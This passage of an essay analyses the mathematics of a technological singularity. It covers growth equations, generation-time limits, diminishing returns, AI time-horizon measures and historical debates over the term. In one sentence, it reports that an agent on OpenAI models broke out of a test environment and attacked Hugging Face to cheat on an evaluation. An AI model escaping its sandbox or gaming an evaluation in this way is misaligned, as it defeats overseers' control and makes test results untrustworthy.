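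However, the argument from a finite world also counts against equations with slower growth. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁴³ bits on the information that a one-kilogram system a metre in size can hold. Starting from one bit, ordinary exponential growth e^t passes that limit at t = 99, Moravec's doubly exponential curve at t = 4.6, and the short model just before t = 1. All three equations must fail in a finite world, so its finiteness doesn't help us choose the one that works best before that happens.

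Sandberg also objects to one of Kurzweil's earlier derivations, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional both to itself and to computing resources, which grow exponentially on their own. It isn't clear why the resources shouldn't depend on knowledge. If they increased even slightly with it, say as its tenth root, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to its own 1.1 power, and the equation would again have a singularity.

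*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shares a difficulty with Vinge's argument, where the power p is unknown. Data from before the machines take over can't be used to choose between the exponent and the logarithm, because the designers' intelligence hasn't yet changed.

Kendiukhov's example assumes that machines double in performance every 18 months and start at a hundredth of the human level. They reach that level after 10 years. If they then take over the design work and growth follows the square rule, the singularity comes 2.2 years later. Misjudging the human level by a factor of ten moves the date by only five years, but if the machines' contribution is logarithmic, no singularity occurs.

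### Diminishing returns

Economists have tried to estimate the exponent from records of research. They start from Jones's equation, which allows inventions to get harder to find:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In applications to AI, A is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work done with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas run out. If β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth from the same amount of research by 29%.

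With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes A grow more slowly than an exponential. But if AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, the number of researchers is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is above 1 if λ is larger than β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. The exponent is 1.1 when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and 0.9 when the two values are swapped. The next table shows how A grows from 1 in both cases, with exponential growth for comparison.

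| Time t | Exponent 0.9 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

Sandberg reports that some growth theorists would allow only the middle column. They required that knowledge be neither zero nor infinite at any finite date, which rules out the curve for 0.9 because it is zero at t = −10. Sandberg finds the requirement unwarranted, since no such model has to hold for all time.

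In "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from the available estimates that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Those estimates are poor. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give substantial probability to values above the threshold, but their ranges also include values below it. This is partly because of how research effort is measured. A count of published papers on vision, for example, misses ideas that came from other fields. The post recommends targeted experiments, which seems right because the exponents in the first and last columns of the table differ by only 0.2.

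*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback loops beyond the one in software research. In its network of sectors, research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

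Two sectors can become infinite in a finite time together even if neither would alone, as technology and capital do in Johansen and Sornette's account. In a simple example, software (x) grows at the rate x^0.5 × y^0.6 and hardware (y) at y^0.5 × x^0.6, both starting from 1. With hardware fixed at 1, software reaches only 36 at t = 10. If both improve, they stay equal, so each grows at the rate x^1.1 and becomes infinite at t = 10.

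In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if task automation advances fast enough. The six-year estimate is for a world where software research is already fully automated, and whether growth becomes infinite still depends on how quickly improvements feed back into further research.

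### The time each cycle takes

In most of these equations, every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord argues that for AI this leaves out an important delay, because a better system has to design its successor, run experiments and train it before the gain can produce further gains. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time.

Other feedback loops have steps too. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. A continuous equation describes that well enough for most purposes, but each step in an AI loop may take months or years.

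No rule of growth can produce a singularity if its steps have a fixed length, as Bellina and colleagues argued for economies. For example, if each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current capability, capability grows doubly exponentially, from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five years.

The average doubling times in those five years are 12, 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. They shrink almost as fast as the intervals in Solomonoff's series, but the generation time stays at one year and there is no singularity. Anyone who tracked only the doubling time would probably conclude that a singularity was near. Ord therefore wants to distinguish doubling time from generation time.

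A fixed delay in a continuous equation makes a singularity impossible, just as a fixed step does. Memory creates a blow-up in Ichida's equations, but that memory includes the most recent past, so it is not a fixed delay. A singularity is also impossible if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum.

It becomes possible if generation times can shrink towards zero. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive generations. Ord proves that capability has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

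- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the number of generations increases.

Both conditions are necessary. If the sum of the generation times is infinite, only finitely many generations finish before any date, and they can't raise capability to infinity. If capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many generations can't take it past that limit. The two conditions are also sufficient, because infinitely many generations then finish by a definite date and carry capability past every level before that date. Ord calls the first condition, that the sum is finite, the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time.

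A singularity requires both conditions. In one of Ord's two examples, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so there is no singularity, however fast capability grows with each generation. In the other, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability. The times now add up to about 100.6 years, but the additions to capability have no limit, so capability becomes infinite after 100.6 years.

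Both processes start from 1. The first goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after 25 months it reaches a number with 620 digits. The second is at about 3 by then. It reaches 70 after 50 years and about 517 after 100 years, seven months before it becomes infinite. Anyone living through these would have far more reason to worry about the first process, which has no singularity.

Moravec had already come across this threshold in the 1990s. If the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, times as long as the first, and a singularity is possible. If it works only n times as fast, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, as in Ord's first example.

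### A floor under the generation time, then a ceiling on capability

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI differ greatly in length. Designing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Designing a better pretraining process, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, while an AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Eth and Davidson also didn't expect AI systems to keep shortening their own training time indefinitely.

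The next table adds a shortest possible interval, or floor, to the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … and gives computer speed as a multiple of the starting speed.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | infinite | no value |
| One day | 2,048 | a number with 114 digits |
| One month | 64 | 262,144 |
| Six months | 16 | 64 |

A one-month floor on the doubling time is only 4% of the first interval, so a modeller could reasonably ignore it at first, but by the sixth doubling it determines the whole interval. From then on, growth is exponential, with speed doubling every month and increasing 4,096-fold a year. Any floor prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the speed reached in the fifth year depends almost entirely on how low the floor is.

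The number with 114 digits can't be right either, because capability would reach some limit first. Ord lists several possible limits. There may be a limit to what any reasoner can achieve, since even a perfect one would need experiments to gain knowledge and would find some systems too chaotic to predict. The best silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack information that people never write down. An AI system might also stall early because of its own weaknesses.

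Ord combines the floor and the ceiling to describe a likely course for an intelligence explosion. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth speeds up. When generation times approach their floor, growth settles into a much faster exponential at machine pace. Eventually the ceiling slows growth, and the curve flattens like a logistic one.

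A hyperbolic equation neglects two terms that become important one after the other. The first is the minimum generation time. The equation may fit well until this minimum matters, after which an exponential one fits. The second is whatever limits capability. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level and acts like the crowding term in a logistic curve. If capability would otherwise double every month, the ceiling reduces growth by 1% at 10,000 times the starting level and by half less than seven months later.

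Ord's sequence requires a ceiling high enough for generation times to reach their floor first. With the one-month floor and a ceiling of only 20 times the starting level, capability would begin to level off before the floor took effect, and there would be no fast exponential phase.

Ord warns against taking comfort in growth staying finite. If AI only made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade's progress every year, leaving little time to notice problems in one system before the next arrived.

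### Measures that become infinite harmlessly

Some measures of AI could become infinite without anything remarkable happening, like the average time between a machine's failures in the earlier example. Ord points out that the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, behaves in a similar way. It is published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

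Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance per hour of making a fatal error on a long task, and this rate falls in a straight line to zero at t = 1. Its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is then 6.9/(1 − t) hours, which is again a hyperbolic curve. The horizon is 6.9 hours at t = 0, 69 hours at t = 0.9, 690 hours at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1. At those four times, the system's success rate on one-hour tasks is 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 100%.

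In recent years METR's time horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in the test, mostly routine professional work at a computer, without ever failing. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, and another system might do harder work with far less computing. Ord adds that horizons measure duration rather than speed, so a longer horizon needn't shorten the generation time.

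METR's test has a more practical limit. As of Ord's paper in August 2026, the test's tasks took people no more than 16 hours, and METR warned against using it to estimate longer horizons. In the example above, the horizon passes 16 hours at t = 0.57. The curve's unusual behavior would come in the remaining time before the infinity, which is more than two-fifths of the total.

If software efficiency, the quantity in the economic models, became infinite, a fixed stock of computers could run an unlimited number of AI researchers, but those researchers might be no more intelligent than before. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that unlimited computing would help as much where no such check exists. But he treats these models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more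 intelligent.

Changing the measure can also create or remove apparent acceleration. Elo ratings for chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but each gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. Taking logarithms turns a doubly exponential curve into an ordinary exponential, but it doesn't remove a true singularity. A singularity is therefore a more objective property than acceleration, though it is harder to observe.

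### What measurements can show

A singularity depends on how growth continues to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range. Slow growth could speed up beyond that range, and fast growth could stop. So measurements can't confirm or rule out a coming singularity unless one assumes a form for the growth equation. Ord still counts them as evidence, because an explosion is more likely if doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress. Near that threshold, though, the errors in current measures are too large to tell whether it does.

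Rising growth rates alone are weak evidence of a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year but never become infinite.

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. His own figures of decades, months and seconds are rough orders of magnitude. They make a lower limit on generation times plausible, since several important loops involve factories or long training runs, but they don't show how far the months could shrink.

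Even with good reports, it would take a while to detect a floor on generation times. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and the second 10.8. If each later one is also 10% shorter, the next two take 9.7 and 8.7 months, and the infinite series adds up to ten years. If generation times are instead falling towards a floor of six months, the next two might take 9.8 and 9.1 months, and the total grows without limit. After nearly three and a half years, the fourth generation's length differs by ten days between the two cases. Companies could learn more by timing the parts of each cycle separately, because an experiment or a factory process that always takes six months would be noticeable long before it accounted for most of the total.

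## Disputes over whether the analogy fits, 2004 to 2026

Few of the people who popularised the singularity were thinking of equations in which growth becomes infinite at a finite time. Kurzweil's 2005 book relied on ordinary exponential curves, which have no such point. By then, critics were already questioning whether "singularity" was the right word.

### How the meanings multiplied

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He explains the word with the function 1/x and the centre of a black hole, but doesn't claim that anything will become infinite. He writes that growth rates will be "finite but so extreme" that they will seem to rupture history, at least to people who haven't merged with their machines.

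His central assumption is that the rate of technical change doubles every decade. If the rate is constant within each decade and doubles from one to the next, the twentieth century contains about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the twenty-first about 20,000. This is ordinary exponential growth. The rate in the 2090s would be about a thousand times the rate in 2000, but the 2090s would not stand out from the decades on either side.

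Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher on AI and its risks, complained that people mixed separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

- Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. It holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
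- Event Horizon is Vinge's. It holds that minds smarter than people will make the future much stranger, and in its strong form that nobody can predict anything about that future.
- Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, holds that smarter minds will build still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, like fission in a critical mass.

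The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do, and the Event Horizon school says such predictions are impossible. That person is also assuming that those minds won't speed anything up, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies.

Of these claims, only the chain of improvements involves a sum that can become infinite. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, the expected total is 10 improvements, counting the first. At 0.99 the expected total is 100, and at 1 or above it is infinite. For a finite-time singularity, the times taken by successive generations of improvements must also add up to a finite total.

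By 2010 Sandberg had listed nine meanings of "singularity", and the table covers the main ones. He thought that few people, if any, believed in the one in which the rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time. He worried that readers who took the word literally would dismiss all the other meanings as physically impossible.

| Sense | Does anything become infinite? | Model that fails | What that model left out |
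|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | No | Straight-line extrapolation | Growth in the rate of change |
| Prediction horizon | No | Forecasts that assume human-level agents | Changes in intelligence |
| Intelligence explosion | Only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling | Progress at the pace of human researchers | Research by machines |
| Phase transition | Usually not | Rules for the old form of organisation | A new level of organisation |
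| Complexity disaster | Yes, in the equations | Ever faster growth | Instability and scarcity |
| Inflexion point | No | Exponential growth | A ceiling |
| Infinite progress | Yes | The growth equation itself | Unknown |

These senses overlap, and the same evidence can support several of them. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, collected turning points from the history of the universe and fitted a logistic curve that put the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and found that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Gerald Hawkins wrote a formula for the dates of "mindsteps", or basic shifts in human thought, in which each interval is a quarter of the one before. The formula gives 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045, and puts infinitely many mindsteps before 2053. That is a true finite-time singularity in the number of mindsteps, but Sandberg points out that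 Hawkins had only five data points.

### Charts of an exponential

Every stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape, apart from its scale, so the curve doesn't mark any particular date. Kurzweil wrote that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. The blogger amitp (2005), who had read to page 10 of Kurzweil's book, objected that the knee always appears near the right-hand edge of the chart. If a quantity doubles every year and the chart is as tall as the latest value, the curve passes a tenth of the chart's height 3.3 years before the edge, whenever the chart is drawn. Taking that point as the knee puts it around 2002 on a chart from 2005 and around 2022 on one from 2025.

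A hyperbolic curve's knee also moves as the chart is extended, but it never gets past t = 1. For x = 1/(1 − t), the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height at t = 0 if the chart ends at t = 0.9, at t = 0.9 if it ends at t = 0.99, and at t = 0.99 if it ends at t = 0.999.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), Kelly turned the moving knee into a general objection, calling the singularity a "traveling mirage". He mainly criticized a chart in Kurzweil's book that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each major event happened against the wait for the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall roughly on a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, where the wait shrinks to nothing. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening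 then.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that a line cannot validly be extended on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He was right about Drum's extension, since the present is infinitely far along that axis. Kelly's example of Franklin is harder to answer. If Franklin had plotted Kurzweil's list of events up to 1800, his line would have bent near the end, because the list has no cluster of events a few years apart in the 1790s. But with his own list, full of recent events that later writers forgot, he might have got a straight line again. Sandberg notes that people have more data on recent times and may find recent events more dramatic. This would make important events seem to come closer together near the present in any century.

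Kurzweil's better reply was that smooth growth can still transform the world once it gets large enough. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it was growing at the same rate, but from 10 million to 80 million, with far larger consequences. This is a crossover, in which a growing quantity overtakes a fixed one. For example, 0.001 × 2^t has no special point of its own, but it overtakes a constant term of 1 just before t = 10.

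A date obtained this way depends on the threshold. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If the power doubles every year, a threshold of a million would have given 2035, and a trillion, 2055.

Kurzweil also told Kelly that the metaphor had never been about infinity. He meant a black hole's event horizon, the image that Vinge also came to prefer. But Kurzweil's own book illustrates the word with a graph of 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero from above, so his readers had some reason to think he meant infinity. He agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event".

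### The blind corner

Brad Templeton (2004) had made a related complaint in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, a year before Kurzweil's book. Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in electronic form, accepted that a change could be so deep that earlier people couldn't understand it, but he argued that the path to it is continuous. He gave language as an example of such a change, since nobody could point to the second when a language capable of Shakespeare arose. He suggested the term "blind corner" instead, meaning a sharp but not impossibly sharp turn that people can't see round until they get there. He admitted that this leaves out the acceleration.

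Reason's *The Telegraph Was America's First Singularity* similarly describes someone in the street who can't see round the side of a circular building. The edge of what this person can see is a type of mathematical singularity called a fold. As the eye follows the wall, the line of sight turns more and more slowly, and it stops turning at the edge. But the fold is a feature of the view, not of the wall, which is equally smooth all the way round, and the edge shifts when the viewer moves.

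Nobody can reach a prediction horizon that always stays the same distance ahead, such as ten years. Vinge's argument depends on a horizon that gets closer each year because it is tied to an event, the arrival of superhuman minds.

Kelly thought that people living through the change wouldn't notice it. He imagined cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are talking, while the others wonder what he means. Brian Atkins disagreed in a comment on Templeton's post, saying that if a machine improved itself very quickly, people might later be able to say that everything changed within 75.8 hours in 2018.

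Both can be right, depending on the scale. The Burgers shock described earlier looks smooth up close but like a jump on a coarse grid. Similarly, 75.8 hours would be a jump for any government, but a machine that thinks a million times faster than people could do more than 8,000 years of human thinking in that time. A continuous path has no single moment of change, but it can still be too fast for people to adapt.

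### Whether the world can have a singularity

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no basis for expecting a literal singularity. Paul Christiano replied in a comment under the post that almost every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population growth, for example, had risen in stages from 0.001% a year to 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but he wanted to know whether technology could allow growth of 10% or 100% a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

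Felten is right about the infinity, but the long population record supports Christiano on the history. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on intelligence explosions believes a quantity will go to infinity, and he doesn't mind a model that works only for a limited time. Such a model can still cover an enormous range. If the crowding term in the earlier example were a million times smaller, the short model's growth rate would be right to within 1% until x had risen ten-million-fold. Sandberg likewise judges a growth model by how well it fits the past and present. As physicists often do, he takes its singularity as a likely sign that other factors will matter near that point.

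Modis makes a stronger objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, arguing that nature has only S-curves, not exponentials. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies a version of this idea to AI by treating capability as a product of several S-curves, one for each component of progress. Four components each growing by 25% a year would together multiply capability by 2.4 every year. As they level off one after another, the yearly factor falls to 2.0, 1.6 and 1.25, and then growth stops unless somebody finds a fifth component. This model has no critical time, but it requires a list of components, which nobody can complete without knowing about future breakthroughs.

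If a singularity is a property of a model, anyone who announces one should be able to name the model that is about to fail. For the industrial revolution, a good candidate is Thomas Malthus's 1798 theory of population.

### Malthus and a singularity in the past

If a singularity is only a change that earlier people couldn't have foreseen, history contains many. Templeton later added that there had been a few before, and Reason applies the term to the telegraph. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued half seriously that the Singularity had already happened, that people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was "over by the close of 1918". He went through the usual signs, such as unpredictable technology, the end of old limits of space and time, and the fusion of people with machines. He gave markets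 and bureaucracies as examples of vast inhuman systems that process information. DeLong, an economic historian, took up the idea and divided the period since 1750 into two stages, one to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns.

This can be used to test the analogy, since the old model and the later figures are both available. It wasn't a singularity in Vinge's sense, though, because people were still the most intelligent agents in 1918.

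In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as it had in North America, while food production can at best rise by a fixed amount in that time. He assumed that Britain had seven million people and just enough food for them. Neither quantity ever becomes infinite in his model, but after a century of doubling Britain would have 112 million people and food for 35 million. Since a population can't exceed its food supply for long, poverty, disease and delayed marriage would have to hold the population down, and wages would stay low.

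Kremer's formula for output on a fixed amount of land makes the idea easier to test. If his α is 2/3 and technology doesn't change, a population eight times as large produces half as much per head. The table uses this rule to calculate output per head forwards from 1450 and back to 1348, and compares the results with rounded estimates by Stephen Broadberry and other economic historians. The estimates cover England until 1600 and Great Britain after that.

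| Year | Population of England, millions | Output per head, 1990 dollars | Output per head under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1348 | 4.8 | 780 | 770 |
| 1450 | 1.9 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 1600 | 4.1 | 1,120 | 810 |
| 1700 | 5.2 | 1,560 | 750 |
| 1800 | 8.7 | 2,080 | 630 |
| 1850 | 16.7 | 3,000 | 510 |

The rule works very well for the Black Death and the epidemics that followed. England lost about 60% of its people, and output per head rose by about a third. After 1450 the estimates diverge from the rule because of the factors it leaves out. These added about 0.2% a year to output per head between 1450 and 1600, 0.4% to 0.5% over the next two centuries, and 1.2% between 1800 and 1850. Population growth subtracted about 0.2% a year before 1600 and 0.1% in the seventeenth century. By this measure, the omitted factors began to outweigh population growth in the seventeenth century, long before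 Malthus wrote.

Wages rose much later than output per head. According to Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins, a day's pay bought builders in southern England roughly half as much in the 1790s as in the late fifteenth century, and it didn't regain its old value until about 1880. Charles Feinstein estimated that the living standards of British working-class families rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Real wages then nearly doubled by 1900. Wages lagged behind output per head partly because people worked more days a year and much of the extra output went to landowners and employers. Malthus was mostly concerned with labourers, so in 1798 he had good evidence for his model.

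Coal was one of the terms he could neglect. By the historian E. A. Wrigley's rule of thumb, an acre of woodland yields about as much heat in a year as a ton of coal. British mines produced about 3 million tons in 1700, equivalent to woodland covering 5% of the island's 57 million acres. They produced 15 million tons in 1800 and about 60 million in 1850, more heat than the island could have supplied in a year if it were all woodland. Cotton, another small term, grew from about 3% of Britain's industrial output in 1770 to 17% by 1801. Imported food and smaller families became important later. English women averaged about five children in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s.

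Britain had 37 million people in 1901, close to the 35 million Malthus thought it could feed after a century. The match was partly luck, since his starting figure was more than three million too low. But by 1901 most of the wheat came from abroad, and wages were far above what his model allowed.

A careful observer in 1790 could have foreseen some of the next century's changes. The first United States census, taken that year, counted 3.9 million people. Four doublings, at the rate Malthus later used, give 63 million for 1890, which matches that year's census. British coal output had grown by about 1.6% a year since 1700, and anyone with the figures could have extended that trend. The extended trend reaches the equivalent of Britain's whole area around 1890, about forty years after output actually reached that level. In a poem published in the early 1790s, the physician Erasmus Darwin predicted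 that steam would soon drive barges and cars. A few years before Malthus wrote, the French philosopher Condorcet suggested that people would come to limit births. Malthus knew of the suggestion and rejected it on moral grounds.

So someone had noticed most of the neglected terms, but it was hard to know which would keep growing and what their combined effect would be. Wages and family size in 1900 depended on several of them at once, and the fall in births went against long experience that prosperity brings earlier marriages and more children.

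Much of the mathematics carries over to this case. A successful model failed because terms its author could reasonably leave out kept growing, and the model gave no indication of what would replace it. But the model contained no infinity, and its failure has no definite date, since the crossover falls in the seventeenth century for output and the nineteenth for wages. A physicist can also often use the full equation to see when a neglected term will matter, but nobody in 1790 had a full equation for society, and historians still don't have one.

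### Claims that the singularity has begun

Public use of the word changed in June 2025, when the head of OpenAI described the singularity as already under way. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman then makes the kind of forecast that a prediction horizon ought to rule out. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. The forecast for 2026 was right, to judge by that autumn's proofs about fluids, so he could evidently still predict some way ahead.

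Altman's essay mostly uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. He writes that progress is "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. As Kelly had complained, an exponential looks this way from every point, so the description can't show that 2025 was special. Altman also has some of the intelligence explosion in mind. He calls AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and notes that progress would be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month.

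On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, like an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). He used the image to mean that the change is irreversible, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil had used it to mean that nobody can see past the horizon. Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that in February Musk described a social network where AI agents talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity. Electrek (2026) pointed out that he had predicted human-level general AI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

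In July Altman said on another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group whether the incident proved Altman right. Jackson said it didn't, because the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. His test is about control, which isn't among Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity".

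Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This is a version of the intelligence explosion with a low threshold, since AI systems already help build their successors. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", which better describes a curve without a critical time.

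In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, complained that none of these executives had said what they meant. He tried several definitions himself. He said people could still switch AI off, hadn't merged with it, and could still predict the future to some extent. Another definition required machines to be better than any person at everything, but he thought AI could do at most two of the ten tasks he had listed for a bet. He wrote this before the autumn's mathematical proofs, so the count may be out of date. His complaint about definitions still holds, because each of his tests concerns a different model and one can fail without the others.

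One measurement bears directly on the intelligence explosion. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, machines would be doing about three-quarters of the work, and if it were worth a tenth as much, about a quarter. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure but cautions that it measures activity, not effective research labour. Machines contributed a negligible amount to research a few years ago and probably contribute more than that now, but the figure doesn't show whether they have overtaken people.

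### Fitting a critical time to AI

In February 2026, Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, which fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and gave a countdown precise to the millisecond. Like the 1960 population paper, it is partly a joke. For four of the measures, the fit kept improving as the critical time moved further away, so a straight line fitted better than any hyperbola. Only the fifth, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, had a best-fitting date, which was in 2034. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving steadily while people's excitement about them was accelerating.

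The part about machines doesn't follow. One of the four measures is a test score that can't exceed 100%. Another is the logarithm of the number of words or word fragments a dollar buys, so a straight line means exponential growth. A third has only two data points, which fit any curve of this kind. He takes the 2034 date as the point where the trend in papers has to break or level off, and doesn't expect infinitely many papers.

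METR's time horizons seem a more natural choice, since they measure what AI systems can do. A hyperbola can appear to fit the data up to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, better than an exponential if one fits the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms. When both are fitted the same way, the exponential fits better. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, proposes the formula with ever faster oscillations that Johansen and Sornette used for share prices. When Johansen and Sornette fitted population data, the oscillations moved the date of the singularity by about two decades, so a date from this formula would need much other support.

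Li and colleagues examine how precisely anyone could date a singularity even with the right equation. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random, and each one makes later ones arrive sooner. Using illustrative values from other research, they set growth proportional to capability to the power 1.39, with a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Without randomness, capability becomes infinite after 16.7 months. If each improvement adds 10%, their formulas give an average time of 17 months with a standard deviation of 2.3 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the standard deviation is 7 months.

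Even for a forecaster who knows all the constants, the uncertainty doesn't shrink relative to the time left. In the version with doublings, the expected wait after three doublings is 8.4 months, with a standard deviation of 3.1 months. The standard deviation is 37% of the expected wait, the same as at the start.

It also takes a long time to tell such a process from steady exponential growth. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, Li and colleagues' approximate formula implies that an observer who knew the starting rate and saw every improvement would need to see about 29 to tell the two apart with a 5% error rate. By then capability would have grown sixteenfold, and about two-thirds of the expected time to the singularity would have passed. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts. Real observers would have less information, because they see papers and product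 releases, not a dated list of every improvement.
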